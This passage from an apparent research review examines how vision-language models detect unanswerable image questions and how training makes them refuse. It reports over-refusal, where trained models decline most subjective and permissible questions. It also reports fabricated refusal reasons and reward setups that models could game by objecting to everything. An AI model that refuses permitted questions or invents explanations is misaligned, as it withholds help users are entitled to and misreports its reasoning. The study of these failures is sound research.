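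He and Chen computed the direction from the judgement prompt and tested it on 326 other questions. At layer 31 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, AUROC was 91.95% for activations from the judgement prompt and still 90.01% for activations from the direct prompt. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the corresponding figures at layer 22 were 94.51% and 93.98%. Yet when simply asked the questions, the 3B and 7B models declined only 13.3% and 18.5% of the unanswerable test questions, respectively.

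This transfer is the best evidence that the models detect missing evidence without being told to look for it. If they worked out answerability only in response to the judgement prompt, the direction found under that prompt should not have separated answerable from unanswerable questions under the direct prompt. Switching prompts changes the activations a great deal, but mostly in ways unrelated to this direction. At the last layer of the smaller model, the average activation moves almost nine times as far at right angles to the answerability direction as along it. He and Chen suggest that much of this movement reflects the change of task from answering to judging.

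### Where the signal weakens

The signal in VAD-R may reflect something narrower than missing evidence. He and Chen also tested a logistic regression that predicts answerability from the scores Qwen2.5-VL-3B assigns to possible first tokens of its answer. Its AUROC was 90.7% on VAD-R but only 57.1% on TUBench and 55.6% on UNK-VQA. A classifier that had learned to detect when things are too small or too hidden to see would show this pattern, but it would help little with clear images that lack the evidence, such as a sharp photograph of a blank wall.

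In *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, Kim, Song and Lim (2026) found almost no signal of answerability, even when they trained and tested probes on the same benchmark. They used 10,000 questions from UNK-VQA, balanced by answerability and type of edit, and left InstructBLIP unchanged. Probes on the module that connects image and text reached an AUROC of 52.1%, and probes on the question features reached 51.1%. The model's confidence in its answer did slightly better, at 53.9%. Larger probes and combinations of signals didn't help.

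They also tested whether a model's reliance on the image shows if a question is answerable. Masking the part of the picture relevant to the question lowered the model's confidence in its original answer by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 for a random mask of the same size. InstructBLIP was therefore using the relevant part. But the size of the drop separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 50.0%, which is chance level. A model asked which city a photo shows might rely heavily on the colour of a shutter. Covering the shutter would then change its confidence a lot, even though the shutter doesn't identify the city.

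These results don't directly contradict those of He and Chen. InstructBLIP is an older model, and Kim and colleagues probed features other than the later language-model layers, where He and Chen found the clearest separation. UNK-VQA may also be harder to separate, since the classifier that worked on VAD-R did poorly on it too. A probe trained on UNK-VQA using the later layers of a Qwen model would help settle which difference matters.

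Text-only models show a similar dependence on the kind of missing information. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer: Cross-Domain and Multi-Turn Generalization of Latent Underspecification Signals*, trained probes on six open models. The probes transferred between two sets of mathematics problems with missing information with AUROCs of 77 to 97%, and between two sets of passages that lacked the answer with AUROCs of 77 to 90%. Transfer between mathematics and passages ranged from worse than chance to excellent, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

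They also found a leak in a dataset that mixes answerable questions with ones nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. A classifier based only on word frequencies reached 94% in telling the two kinds apart, because the dataset's creators had taken them from different sources. A high probe score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model represents whether anyone can know the answer.

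### Answers that match with and without the image

Asadi and colleagues showed that models describe images they never received. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal sign of the same behaviour when the image is present. They ran each question with and without its image, then labelled the response given with the image. They called it mirage-like if the two answers matched and their wording was very similar, and non-mirage-like if the model had said it couldn't answer without the image.

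To prevent a probe from relying on the topic, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and looked for pairs of versions with opposite labels. Each pair had the same image and nearly the same question. As a further control, they trained a text classifier on the responses alone.

On these matched pairs, linear probes on the activations passed between layers were right 72.2% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The text classifier was right 64.9% and 52.2% of the time, so word choice in the response doesn't explain the whole signal, but the probes' advantage is only seven to nine percentage points. When Ben-Levi and colleagues used all the examples instead of matched pairs, the text classifier beat the linear probe for both models.

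A probe on the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, at 91.8% for Ovis and 77.4% for Qwen. This result is partly circular because the label depends on how the model behaves without the image, and the probe's input includes activations from that same run.

The labels also do not measure whether evidence is missing. A mirage-like response can be correct, and the image may well have contained the answer. The experiment gives modest evidence that activations reflect whether a response depends on the image, a property Kim and colleagues found to be unrelated to answerability in their model.

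Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from a false internal image, but they didn't alter the activations to test this.

### Changing the answer by changing the activations

A probe can find information that the model never uses, because researchers choose the label and train the probe to predict it, and the model's later layers may not use the direction the probe finds when they produce the answer. Activation steering tests more directly whether the model uses a direction. Researchers add the direction to the activations while the model runs and see whether its answers change.

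Suresh and colleagues built a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for questions a model had answered from the average for questions it had refused. All the questions came from *MoHoBench*, and the two groups had the same mix of question types. They then added a fixed amount of this direction at one layer of InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

After steering, refusal rates rose in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 20 of them. Without any added instruction, the rates rose by 8.0, 4.4 and 5.2 points from 13.9, 26.6 and 34.7%, respectively, so the models still answered most of the questions.

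| Control | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of the same length | The refusal direction added 5.8 to 11.9 points more | Any disturbance of that size causes refusals |
| Direction built after shuffling the refused and answered labels within each question type | The refusal direction added 4.9 to 10.4 points more | The question types alone produce the effect |
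| 704 requests per model to describe an image | No refusals | The model refuses everything |
| 650 exam questions with images | Accuracy changed by at most 0.46 points | Steering badly damages general ability |

The first two controls used one random seed and two of the seven prompts. Descriptions are also an easy test of over-refusal, because any visible image supports some description. A stricter test would be to ask a steered model which city a photograph of the Eiffel Tower shows.

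Every question used to build the direction was unanswerable, so the direction separates refusing from answering and can't show that a model recognises missing evidence. Depending on the condition, 42.6 to 81.6% of the new refusals cited missing or unsuitable visual evidence, and most of the others gave no clear reason. Suresh and colleagues therefore conclude that the direction can influence refusal, but they don't claim that the unmodified model uses it to work out whether a question is answerable.

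In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered LLaVA-1.6 with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They found features that were more active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" and others that were more active when it correctly answered. They strengthened the first group and weakened the second, making larger changes when the first group was already active.

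On UNK-VQA, steering raised correct abstentions from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered correct answers to answerable questions from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean in the table is low if either rate is low.

| Method | Correct abstentions (%) | Correct answers (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 33.2 | 37.5 | 35.2 |
| Steering with sparse features | 50.3 | 31.5 | 38.7 |
| Steering with ordinary activations | 45.2 | 33.1 | 38.2 |
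| Raising the score of "Unanswerable" | 43.3 | 31.2 | 36.3 |
| Rejecting answers the model doubts on a second look | 48.5 | 30.4 | 37.3 |
| Instruction to abstain | 93.8 | 6.1 | 11.5 |

Simply making the model more likely to choose "Unanswerable" reduced correct answers about as much as feature steering did, but increased correct abstentions by seven points less. A general bias towards that option therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement from feature steering. Steering with ordinary activations did nearly as well overall, so using sparse features added little.

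The effect of steering depended on why a question was unanswerable. On MM-UPD, Hasanov and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model answered the solvable version and declined the unsolvable one. When the question didn't fit the image, steering raised this score from 53.4% to 57.6%, the best result of any method they tried. When the correct option was missing, steering raised it from 24.6% to 30.2%, but rejecting low-probability answers reached 41.3%. Both benchmarks offered "Unanswerable" or a similar option, so these gains don't establish that a steered model would decline the city question without that option.

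He and Chen's answerability direction would be a better candidate for steering, because it separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They didn't steer with it, but they did train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to bring its direct-prompt scores closer to its judgement-prompt scores. With this step, the model correctly decided whether to answer or decline 77.3% of the time, only slightly more than the 76.7% from similar training without it. Their main method, Rep2Act, instead trains the decision itself. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports that steering text-only models along an unanswerability direction induces abstention.

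Even a causal signal may not improve a system much. Kamiński and colleagues used their probes to decide when a text model should abstain or ask for more information. On single questions, this worked better than letting the model answer normally but worse than a one-line instruction to abstain. In conversations, using the probes to time requests for information led the model to ask at the right moments far more often than random timing did, but it didn't reliably improve the final answers over ordinary generation. Much of the remaining difficulty was in how the models used the extra information.

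### Whether training causes the gap

He and Chen suggest that instruction tuning and preference optimisation reward answers so heavily that models give them even when their activations indicate that evidence is missing. This is plausible, since common instruction datasets contain few justified refusals and many rewards favour guessing.

Their experiments don't test this hypothesis, because they probed both models only after instruction tuning. Testing it would require measuring answerability AUROC and direct abstention in the same model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimisation. If He and Chen are right, AUROC should stay high while abstention falls.

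Models might instead rarely abstain even before alignment training, because captions seldom mention what a picture does not show. The pretrained mPLUG-Owl's low uncertainty score on CoSimUE is weak evidence for this. Ben-Levi and colleagues attribute mirages to reinforcement learning, but they also do not compare models before and after it.

Suresh and colleagues come closest to having the necessary models. They trained new versions of the three models they steered, but built and tested the refusal direction only in the originals.

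## Training models to decline unanswerable questions

*MoHoBench* and Suresh and colleagues both trained models on unanswerable questions and compared them with the originals to find out whether training makes uncertainty hallucinations rarer. After supervised fine-tuning, every model they tested refused more than 87% of the unanswerable questions. But neither experiment measured how often the trained models refuse hard questions that can be answered from the image, so the models may have become better at recognising missing evidence or may only refuse more often.

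Both experiments compare SFT and DPO with two other preference methods:

- ORPO adds a preference term to the supervised loss, based on the odds of the preferred and rejected responses, and needs no reference model.
- SimPO also needs no reference model, and compares the two responses by their average log-probability per token.

### More refusals, worse reasons

*MoHoBench* trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two sizes of InternVL2.5. It used responses from four large models to build 5,000 pairs in which a refusal is preferred to an attempted answer. GPT-4o and o1 then improved the wording of the refusals. To guard against over-refusal, *MoHoBench* also added 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections to models' responses.

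The three original models refused between 13.1% and 28.9% of 1,320 new questions. After SFT they refused 95.7% to 98.9%, and after ORPO 96.7% to 97.5%. DPO raised the refusal rate to 96.9% for the larger InternVL model and 89.5% for the smaller one. The lowest rate after any training was 83.0%, for the smaller InternVL model with SimPO.

Refusals also increased on images from another source. Training with DPO on COCO photographs alone raised the larger InternVL model's refusal rate on HaloQuest images from 8.8% to 95.5%.

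The models' reasons for refusing often got worse, however. A judge model rated them from 1 to 10:

| Model | Original | SFT | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.99 | 3.10 | 3.69 | 6.20 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 5.10 | 3.32 | 3.62 | 4.88 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 6.52 | 3.56 | 4.27 | 6.75 |

Part of this drop could come from the judge rating a different set of refusals. The original models refused few questions, probably the ones where the problem was easiest to explain, while the trained models refused nearly all. But in the InternVL models, DPO led to almost as many refusals as SFT and kept the quality of the reasons close to the original. Most of the drop after SFT must therefore come from SFT itself.

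In the scoring guide, a refusal gets 3 if it contains some relevant words but no detailed explanation, and the SFT averages are close to 3. A model that replied "I can't determine that from the image" to every question would score about the same without identifying what is missing from any particular image.

### A short instruction compared with training

Suresh and colleagues trained InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,000 examples and tested them on 900 *MoHoBench* questions about 176 images that were not in the training data. They also gave the original models, but not the trained ones, a short instruction before each question to refuse and explain why if the image lacked enough evidence or the answer was uncertain. The table gives the share of questions refused.

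| Model | Original (%) | Original with instruction (%) | SFT (%) | ORPO (%) | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 40.9 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 40.4 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 65.4 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 31.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 65.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 88.7 | 38.9 |

For InternVL3-8B, the instruction added 38.9 points and DPO added only 4.6. Using both gave 70.4%, so DPO contributed little even when the instruction allowed the model to refuse. But the smaller InternVL model reached about 40% with either DPO or the instruction, and 75.1% with both.

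The effect of the evidence instruction depends on where it appears in the prompt. Putting it after the question lowered refusals by about 8 points in both InternVL models but raised them by 15 points in Qwen. Suresh and colleagues also tried an instruction to refuse only harmful requests, which should have had no effect on these harmless questions. It changed refusal rates by −2 to +6 points in the two larger models but raised them by 10 to 13 points in InternVL3-2B. Some of that model's response to the evidence instruction may therefore be a reaction to any mention of refusing.

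The overall rates combine question types with very different refusal rates. Without any instruction, the original Qwen model refused 57.2% of the questions that depend on missing context, the type most like the city question, but only 6.2% of the subjective ones. With the instruction, these rates rose to 80.6% and 44.3%.

The trained models must have refused most subjective questions too. Of the 900 questions, 305 are subjective or philosophical. Even if InternVL3-2B refused all 595 others after SFT, it must have refused at least 64% of the subjective ones to reach its overall refusal rate. For Qwen the minimum is 85%. If giving a plain opinion isn't a hallucination, many of these refusals made the models less useful without preventing an error.

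### Refusing and answering in the same reply

Some of the trained models' replies both refuse and answer. A model might reply that the picture doesn't show which city this is, then add that the balconies are typical of Lyon and that the photo was taken there. Suresh and colleagues gave each response one main label, either an answer or a type of refusal, and separately marked whether it mixed the two. When the original models were given no instruction, at most 2.4% of their replies were mixed. The share reached 27.9% for InternVL3-2B after SFT, 33.2% for the same model after ORPO, and 24.1% for Qwen after DPO.

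The main label and the mixed label are separate, so the exact number of clean refusals is unknown, but the minimum can be calculated. After SFT, InternVL3-2B gave 789 refusals and 251 mixed responses. If all the mixed responses were among the refusals, the model cleanly refused 60% of the questions, which is lower than the 87.7% in the table but still far higher than the original model's 13.9%.

Mixed responses may also explain an odd result in *MoHoBench*. After SFT, the rated helpfulness of InternVL2.5-8B's responses rose from 3.97 to 6.97 out of 10, even though the model refused almost everything and explained its refusals badly. A reply that refuses but then discusses the question could still score well for helpfulness.

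Suresh and colleagues classified nearly all refusals after SFT as evidence-based, up from 62–71% in the original models. This is compatible with the poor reasons in *MoHoBench* because the two scales have different standards. "The image doesn't contain enough information" counts as evidence-based because it cites missing evidence, but it would get a low score for quality because it doesn't identify what is missing. A high share of evidence-based refusals after training may mean only that the model has learned a standard phrase.

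### Why DPO had such different effects

DPO raised the refusal rate of InternVL2.5-8B by 84 points in *MoHoBench*, but it raised that of InternVL3-8B by less than 5 points in the later study. DPO had a large effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in both studies. The discrepancy is therefore in the InternVL results, which come from different versions of the model.

The judges probably account for little of the difference. *MoHoBench* counted indirect refusals as refusals, while Suresh and colleagues counted hedged answers as answers. Even under this stricter rule, InternVL3-8B refused 90.3% of questions after SFT. The two studies also measured similar refusal rates for the original Qwen model, at 28.9% and 34.7%.

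Another possible explanation is the DPO loss, which depends on how much the probability of a refusal has risen relative to that of the rejected answer since the start of training. This loss can fall while refusals remain rare. Suppose the probability of a particular refusal rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, while the rejected answer stays at 10%. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.406, but the model will almost never give that refusal. SFT directly raises the probability of the refusal, and ORPO includes the same supervised term. SFT and ORPO were the two methods that worked on all three models in the later study. DPO and SimPO lack that term, so their effect depends more on the model's starting point and on how far training moves it.

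The training set-up may have limited how much DPO changed the InternVL models. DPO needs a frozen reference model as well as the one being trained. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 32 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter, but Suresh and colleagues recorded only 25.4 GB for InternVL's DPO run, against 47.9 GB for SFT. The DPO run must have saved memory, perhaps by using LoRA, and that could have weakened its effect. However, Qwen's DPO run used a similar 26.4 GB and still reached 88.7%, so the set-up can't be the whole explanation.

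Differences in learning rate also make it hard to rank the methods. *MoHoBench* trained DPO at half the learning rate of SFT, and SimPO at a tenth of the DPO rate, so its comparison reflects these settings as well as the methods. SimPO brought Qwen to 99.6% in that study but only to 38.9% in the later one, so a developer cannot predict from either result how SimPO will perform in general.

### What the over-refusal tests can detect

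Suresh and colleagues asked each trained model to describe each of the 176 test images, and none of the models refused. The over-refusal rate on such requests is probably below 2%. But describing images is an easy test here, as it was for steering, and the request looks nothing like the questions the models had learned to refuse.

Accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions with images, is a somewhat harder test, since a model that refused those questions would lose marks. The largest drop was 2.15 points, for Qwen after SFT, which could be due to chance. Refusal training therefore didn't cause widespread refusals on exam questions. But these questions have a recognisable format, often with a list of options, and a model could learn to answer them while refusing ordinary questions about photographs.

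In *MoHoBench*, most of the drops on the same exams were also small, the largest being 3 points for Qwen after ORPO. The one large drop was in the experiment with HaloQuest images, where Qwen's exam accuracy fell from 50.85% to 17.03% after DPO on COCO photographs alone. The trained model also refused 99.91% of the unanswerable questions. Guessing among four options would get 25%, so it may often have refused to choose an option. The paper doesn't comment on the 17.03% figure, which could also be a misprint or the result of a failed run. The other models in that experiment lost less than 2 points.

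Measuring over-refusal properly requires answerable questions that resemble the unanswerable ones. He and Chen's benchmark, VAD-R, comes closer to this. Half of its questions are answerable, and a classifier given only the wording can't distinguish them from the other half.

### Training an explicit decision

He and Chen used VAD-R to test a training method called Rep2Act. The model first produces a single token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable. It then writes its reasoning and either answers or explains what is missing. The training adds three losses to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

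The first trains a small classifier to predict A or U from the activations in the model's later layers. When the model is in use, its decision combines the classifier's probability with the probability the model assigns to the token.

The second makes the choice between the two tokens more decisive:

L = max(0, γ − s(v_A − v_U))

- v_A and v_U are the scores the model gives to the two tokens before converting them to probabilities.
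- s is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one.
- γ is the required margin, which He and Chen set to 1.

If the model gives U a score of 2.4 and A a score of 2.0 on an unanswerable question, the correct token, U, is ahead by only 0.4. The loss is still 0.6, so training keeps widening the gap.

The third loss addresses replies that contradict the decision. It penalises the model unless the reference reasoning and answer are more likely, by a set margin, after the correct token than after the wrong one. A model that picks U and then names a city would do badly on this loss.

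He and Chen trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 1,226 VAD-R questions, 1,703 answerable science questions and 1,703 unanswerable VizWiz questions. They measured action accuracy, the share of questions that a model attempted when answerable or declined when unanswerable. An attempt at an answerable question counts as correct even if the answer is wrong. On the 300 test questions, action accuracy rose from 56.67% to 86.33% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 59.33% to 88.67% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

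Supervised fine-tuning alone did less well, and the result depended on the format of the example responses:

| Training of the 3B model | Answerable questions attempted (%) | Unanswerable questions declined (%) | Action accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| SFT, short replies | 98.0 | 28.0 | 63.0 |
| SFT, short replies after reasoning | 81.3 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| SFT, detailed replies | 92.0 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
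| SFT, detailed replies after reasoning | 88.0 | 65.3 | 76.7 |
| Rep2Act | 86.7 | 86.0 | 86.3 |

These results are far from the near-total refusal that SFT produced in *MoHoBench*. When answerable and unanswerable questions have similar wording, a model can't do well by learning which kinds of question to refuse. After SFT on short replies without reasoning, the model tried to answer 72% of the unanswerable questions. Rep2Act still declined 13.3% of the answerable questions, which a test based on image descriptions would not have revealed.

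Rep2Act seems to have improved more than the models' willingness to refuse. When He and Chen asked the original models whether each question was answerable, the smaller one was right 74.7% of the time and the larger one 83.4%. SFT brought the smaller model to about 77%, only slightly better than this judgement prompt. Rep2Act beat the prompt by 12 points for the smaller model and 5 for the larger. Probes on the original models' activations had separated answerable from unanswerable questions even better, so the training may mostly have helped the models use information they already represented.

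The extra losses worked best together. Without the second and third losses, the 3B model's action accuracy was 73.0%. Adding either one raised it to about 78%, and adding both raised it to 86.3%. Adding only the margin loss lowered the share of replies that matched the chosen token from 95.7% to 89.0%. With the third loss included, the share was 99.3%.

A model can correctly refuse a question but give a false explanation. He and Chen compared Rep2Act with the classifier based on first-token scores. When this classifier predicts "unanswerable", the method inserts the start of an apology into the unchanged model's reply. With the 3B model, the method chose correctly whether to answer or refuse 81.3% of the time. But when He and Chen also required a correct answer or a correct explanation of the missing evidence, it scored 26.0%, below the original model's 30.0%. The inserted apology ended in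 "because", and the model often made up a reason to complete it.

### Limited transfer to other kinds of missing evidence

The learned decision about whether to answer carried over only partly to TUBench, a benchmark with unanswerable questions about code, geometry, tables and photographs. He and Chen used the benchmark's own prompts and scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of unanswerable questions the model identifies) and precision (the share of questions it calls unanswerable that really are).

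| Part of TUBench | Original 3B model (F1, %) | Rep2Act 3B (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.0 | 42.1 |
| Geometry | 23.2 | 40.1 |
| Tables | 19.0 | 62.2 |
| Photographs | 69.1 | 68.6 |
| Average | 29.6 | 53.3 |

The average is slightly above GPT-4o's 52.2% and almost the same as GPT-4o mini's 53.5%. All of the improvement came from code, geometry and tables. On photographs, the part closest to the city question, F1 didn't improve and accuracy fell from 71.4% to 68.2%.

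Transfer was weaker when the model simply received the question. Its action accuracy rose from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench, where attempting every question would score 51.1%, and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA, where declining every question would score 53.8%. Rep2Act had learned mainly from objects that are too small or hidden, which seems to have helped little when an image didn't settle a question for other reasons.

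### Reinforcement learning on questions about images

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on questions that contradict the picture. One example pairs a photograph of a dog surfing, with no ball in it, with a question about the colour of the ball. A language model rewrote existing questions about photographs to contradict the pictures, and human annotators checked the results. In reinforcement learning, a response earned +1 if another language model judged that it matched the reference reply, such as "The image does not contain a ball", and −1 otherwise.

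Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced hallucinations most, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave more stable results. They limited reinforcement learning to 1,000 examples, compared with 10,000 for SFT, because longer training made the models collapse. Text models have collapsed in similar ways when rewarded for abstaining.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about the city question, because a model with accurate perception can tell from the image that there is no ball and reject the question about it. Every training question also has a false premise, so a model could get most of the reward by objecting to every question.

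A contest entry, *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025), trains models to choose between answering and refusing. The contest gave 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 1 for an error. The team labelled a question unanswerable if its own system usually got it wrong, then trained with supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs and reinforcement learning. The preference pairs favoured "I don't know" over a hallucinated answer on unanswerable questions, and a correct answer over "I don't know" on the others.

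The reward in the last stage was +k for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error, so guessing has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when the chance of being right is above 1/(1 + k). Like the fixed rewards in the text experiments, this one can favour a likely guess even when the image doesn't support it.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses a reward that would suit missing evidence better, but so far only for text. On unanswerable questions, the model earns reward both for abstaining and for identifying the missing information. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model was much better than the original at abstaining and explaining why, and it still did well on answerable questions. A similar reward for questions about images would give no credit for the empty explanations that SFT produced in *MoHoBench*.

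### The same request with a different image

The strictest way to test whether a model recognizes impossible requests, rather than refusing out of habit, is to keep the wording fixed and change only the image. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with mazes, testing models that both interpret and edit images. Each pair of images has the same instruction to draw a path through the maze, but one extra wall makes the second maze impossible. In six other categories, the image stays the same and the instruction changes slightly, so that one request is possible and the other is not.

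The best editing model Shi and colleagues tested completed 68.4% of the possible requests and refused only 0.4% of the impossible ones. Telling models they could refuse made some refuse more often, but slightly lowered editing accuracy in most. The researchers then trained a model on both kinds of request. It completed 74.3% of the possible requests and refused just 0.8% of them, while refusing 93.0% of the impossible ones. Greater reluctance alone could not explain these results. Still, noticing that a maze has no exit is different from noticing that a photograph doesn't identify a city, because the wall blocking the path is visible.

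Chandu and colleagues had already used the same approach for questions in 2024. For part of their dataset, they removed the object a question asks about and filled the gap with plausible background, which made the question unanswerable. For the rest, GPT-4 wrote one answerable and one unanswerable question from the same caption. To check whether models might be learning to spot traces of editing instead of the missing object, the researchers also removed unrelated objects from the images for answerable questions. Performance changed little.

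They trained Qwen-VL-Chat on these pairs with several methods. F1 here is computed for "I don't know" replies on a test set where about half the questions are unanswerable, so unnecessary refusals lower it.

| Training of Qwen-VL-Chat | F1 for "I don't know" (%) | Accuracy on all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 63.9 |
| Decline when confidence is below a threshold | 73.4 | 66.9 |
| SFT on the pairs | 85.5 | 78.6 |
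| SFT, with wrongly answered questions relabelled "I don't know" | 85.8 | 78.3 |
| DPO on the pairs | 74.3 | 69.3 |
| SFT on LLaVA's instruction data | 61.6 | 62.6 |
| DPO on ordinary preference data | 62.0 | 61.5 |

SFT on the pairs worked much better than DPO, which did little better than a simple confidence threshold. The gain from SFT carried over to UNK-VQA, where accuracy rose from 41.3% to 60.7%. That benchmark uses different edits and questions, so the model had probably learned more than patterns specific to its training set.

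When Chandu and colleagues instruction-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the pairs alone, its accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, was 50.0%, compared with 76.9% after its usual training. Adding LLaVA's ordinary instruction data raised accuracy to 77.4% without weakening the model's performance on unanswerable questions. The drop may have come partly from over-refusal and partly from having too few ordinary questions in training.

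Training models to say "I don't know" did not reliably reduce how often they invented objects. Qwen-VL-Chat's F1 on POPE rose from 81.3% to 86.3% after SFT on the pairs, but SFT on LLaVA's data alone raised it to 85.6%. On AMBER, which also tests for false attributes and relations, the score fell from 87.7% to 81.3% after SFT on the pairs.

The last two rows of the table are the best evidence here about ordinary alignment training, because the preference data reflected judgements of helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics and were not designed to teach refusal. DPO on these data lowered F1 by 4 points. The whole drop came from ambiguous questions and questions about events that the picture can't reveal, such as what will happen next. On the group that includes questions about missing information, such as the city, F1 hardly changed, from 65.5% to 66.1%.

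## Preference training against invented objects

Most preference optimisation for vision-language models aims to stop them inventing objects, attributes and relations, not to teach them to decline questions. These errors are easier to train against because the picture shows whether, for example, there is a fork on the table. The training often works well on LLaVA-1.5, the model on which researchers have tested most of these methods. The usual tests can't show whether it also makes a model less likely to name a city when the picture doesn't show which city it is.

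### What POPE, CHAIR and AMBER measure

POPE, the yes-or-no test of whether an object is in a photograph, has three sets of 3,000 questions, and each set covers 500 photographs. The correct answer to half the questions is yes. One set uses absent objects chosen at random, another uses common ones, and the third, called adversarial, uses objects that usually appear with something in the photograph. The adversarial set mostly tests for co-occurrence hallucinations. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects that it confirms.

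CHAIR instead tests descriptions. Software picks out the objects that a caption mentions and compares them with a list of what is in the photograph. There are two scores:

- CHAIR-i = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned
- CHAIR-s = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

The Object HalBench benchmark uses the same two scores on 300 images. AMBER has 1,004 images with more detailed annotations. It reports CHAIR-i as well as the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination and the share of annotated objects that the description mentions, called coverage. A separate part of AMBER has over 14,000 yes-or-no questions.

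None of these scores would detect an uncertainty hallucination about a city. If a caption for the white wall reads "a wall in Lyon", CHAIR counts the wall but not Lyon, because its list of objects doesn't include cities. POPE has no questions whose correct answer is "I can't tell". A model could therefore get a perfect score on all three tests and still name a city for every photograph.

### Where the preference pairs come from

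In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) group the methods by how researchers make the preference pairs. Researchers can correct a model's mistakes and prefer the correction, add mistakes to a correct response and reject the result, or have the model generate both responses and prefer the better one.

RLHF-V, an early method, used about 1,400 human corrections. HA-DPO used GPT-4 to make the corrections instead. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment* (Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) introduced HALVA, which uses inserted mistakes, such as changing "a young man in a white shirt" to "a young woman in a black dress". Its loss applies only to the changed phrases, so it doesn't penalise the rest of the response. HALVA lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 50.0% to 41.4%, and HA-DPO lowered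 it to 38.2%. HALVA did better than HA-DPO on AMBER, where Yang and colleagues found hallucinations in 34.7% of the original model's descriptions, 32.2% of HALVA's and 35.6% of HA-DPO's.

Newer methods rely more on the model's own responses. In *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each question 16 times during training. Another language model scores the answers against a reference, and the method pairs good answers with much worse ones. It also generates an image to match each bad answer, so the model learns to link the good answer to the real photograph.

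A model can also help check its own descriptions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5 caption 500 photographs and then asked it about each object it had invented. Deleting the objects it then identified as absent reduced CHAIR-s from 49.0% to 36.0%. Their training method, OSCAR, generates several continuations of a caption and prompts the model to check whether each new sentence mentions anything absent. A sentence's reward rises with the probability of the answer "no". A complete caption receives a further reward for quality, but only if every object it names is in the photograph's annotations.

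These methods would handle the city question badly. "This street is in Lyon" mentions no absent object, so it would pass both of OSCAR's checks. HALVA's method needs a correct phrase to corrupt, and a photograph of a white wall doesn't show which city is correct. If a model names a city in all 16 of its answers, it has no example of abstaining to learn from. A reference answer could provide one, but only if its writer noticed that the evidence was missing.

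### Inventing less by saying less

A description can contain fewer invented objects because it is shorter. Suppose the annotations for the dining-table photograph list ten objects. Before training, a model mentions seven of them and adds a fork that isn't there, so CHAIR-i is 12.5% and coverage is 70%. After training, it mentions only four and stops before the cutlery, so CHAIR-i falls to zero and coverage falls to 40%. If asked directly, the model may still say that there is a fork.

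Preference pairs can encourage a model to give shorter responses. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) used two language models to check whether each preferred response was better than the rejected one. In one version of this check, they gave the models an example in which the rejected response describes a child with a red umbrella and a dog nearby, while the preferred response says only that the child is holding an umbrella. The preferred response is better because the image supports neither the dog nor the colour, but a model trained on many such pairs could learn that shorter is better.

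Alqahtani and colleagues trained four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B using 8,386 pairs from an earlier project. One version used standard DPO, and another gave more weight to serious errors. The other two used the judges to filter and repair the pairs, and also adjusted the loss for severity. The table gives the range across the trained versions, but the POPE figures leave out one version with no valid result.

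| Measure (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 35.90 | 25.10–26.90 |
| AMBER, CHAIR-i | 7.70 | 5.20–5.60 |
| AMBER, coverage | 51.70 | 49.60–50.40 |
| Object HalBench, CHAIR-s | 53.00 | 36.00–40.33 |
| POPE adversarial, precision | 89.92 | 90.25–90.70 |
| POPE adversarial, recall | 79.13 | 78.07–78.33 |
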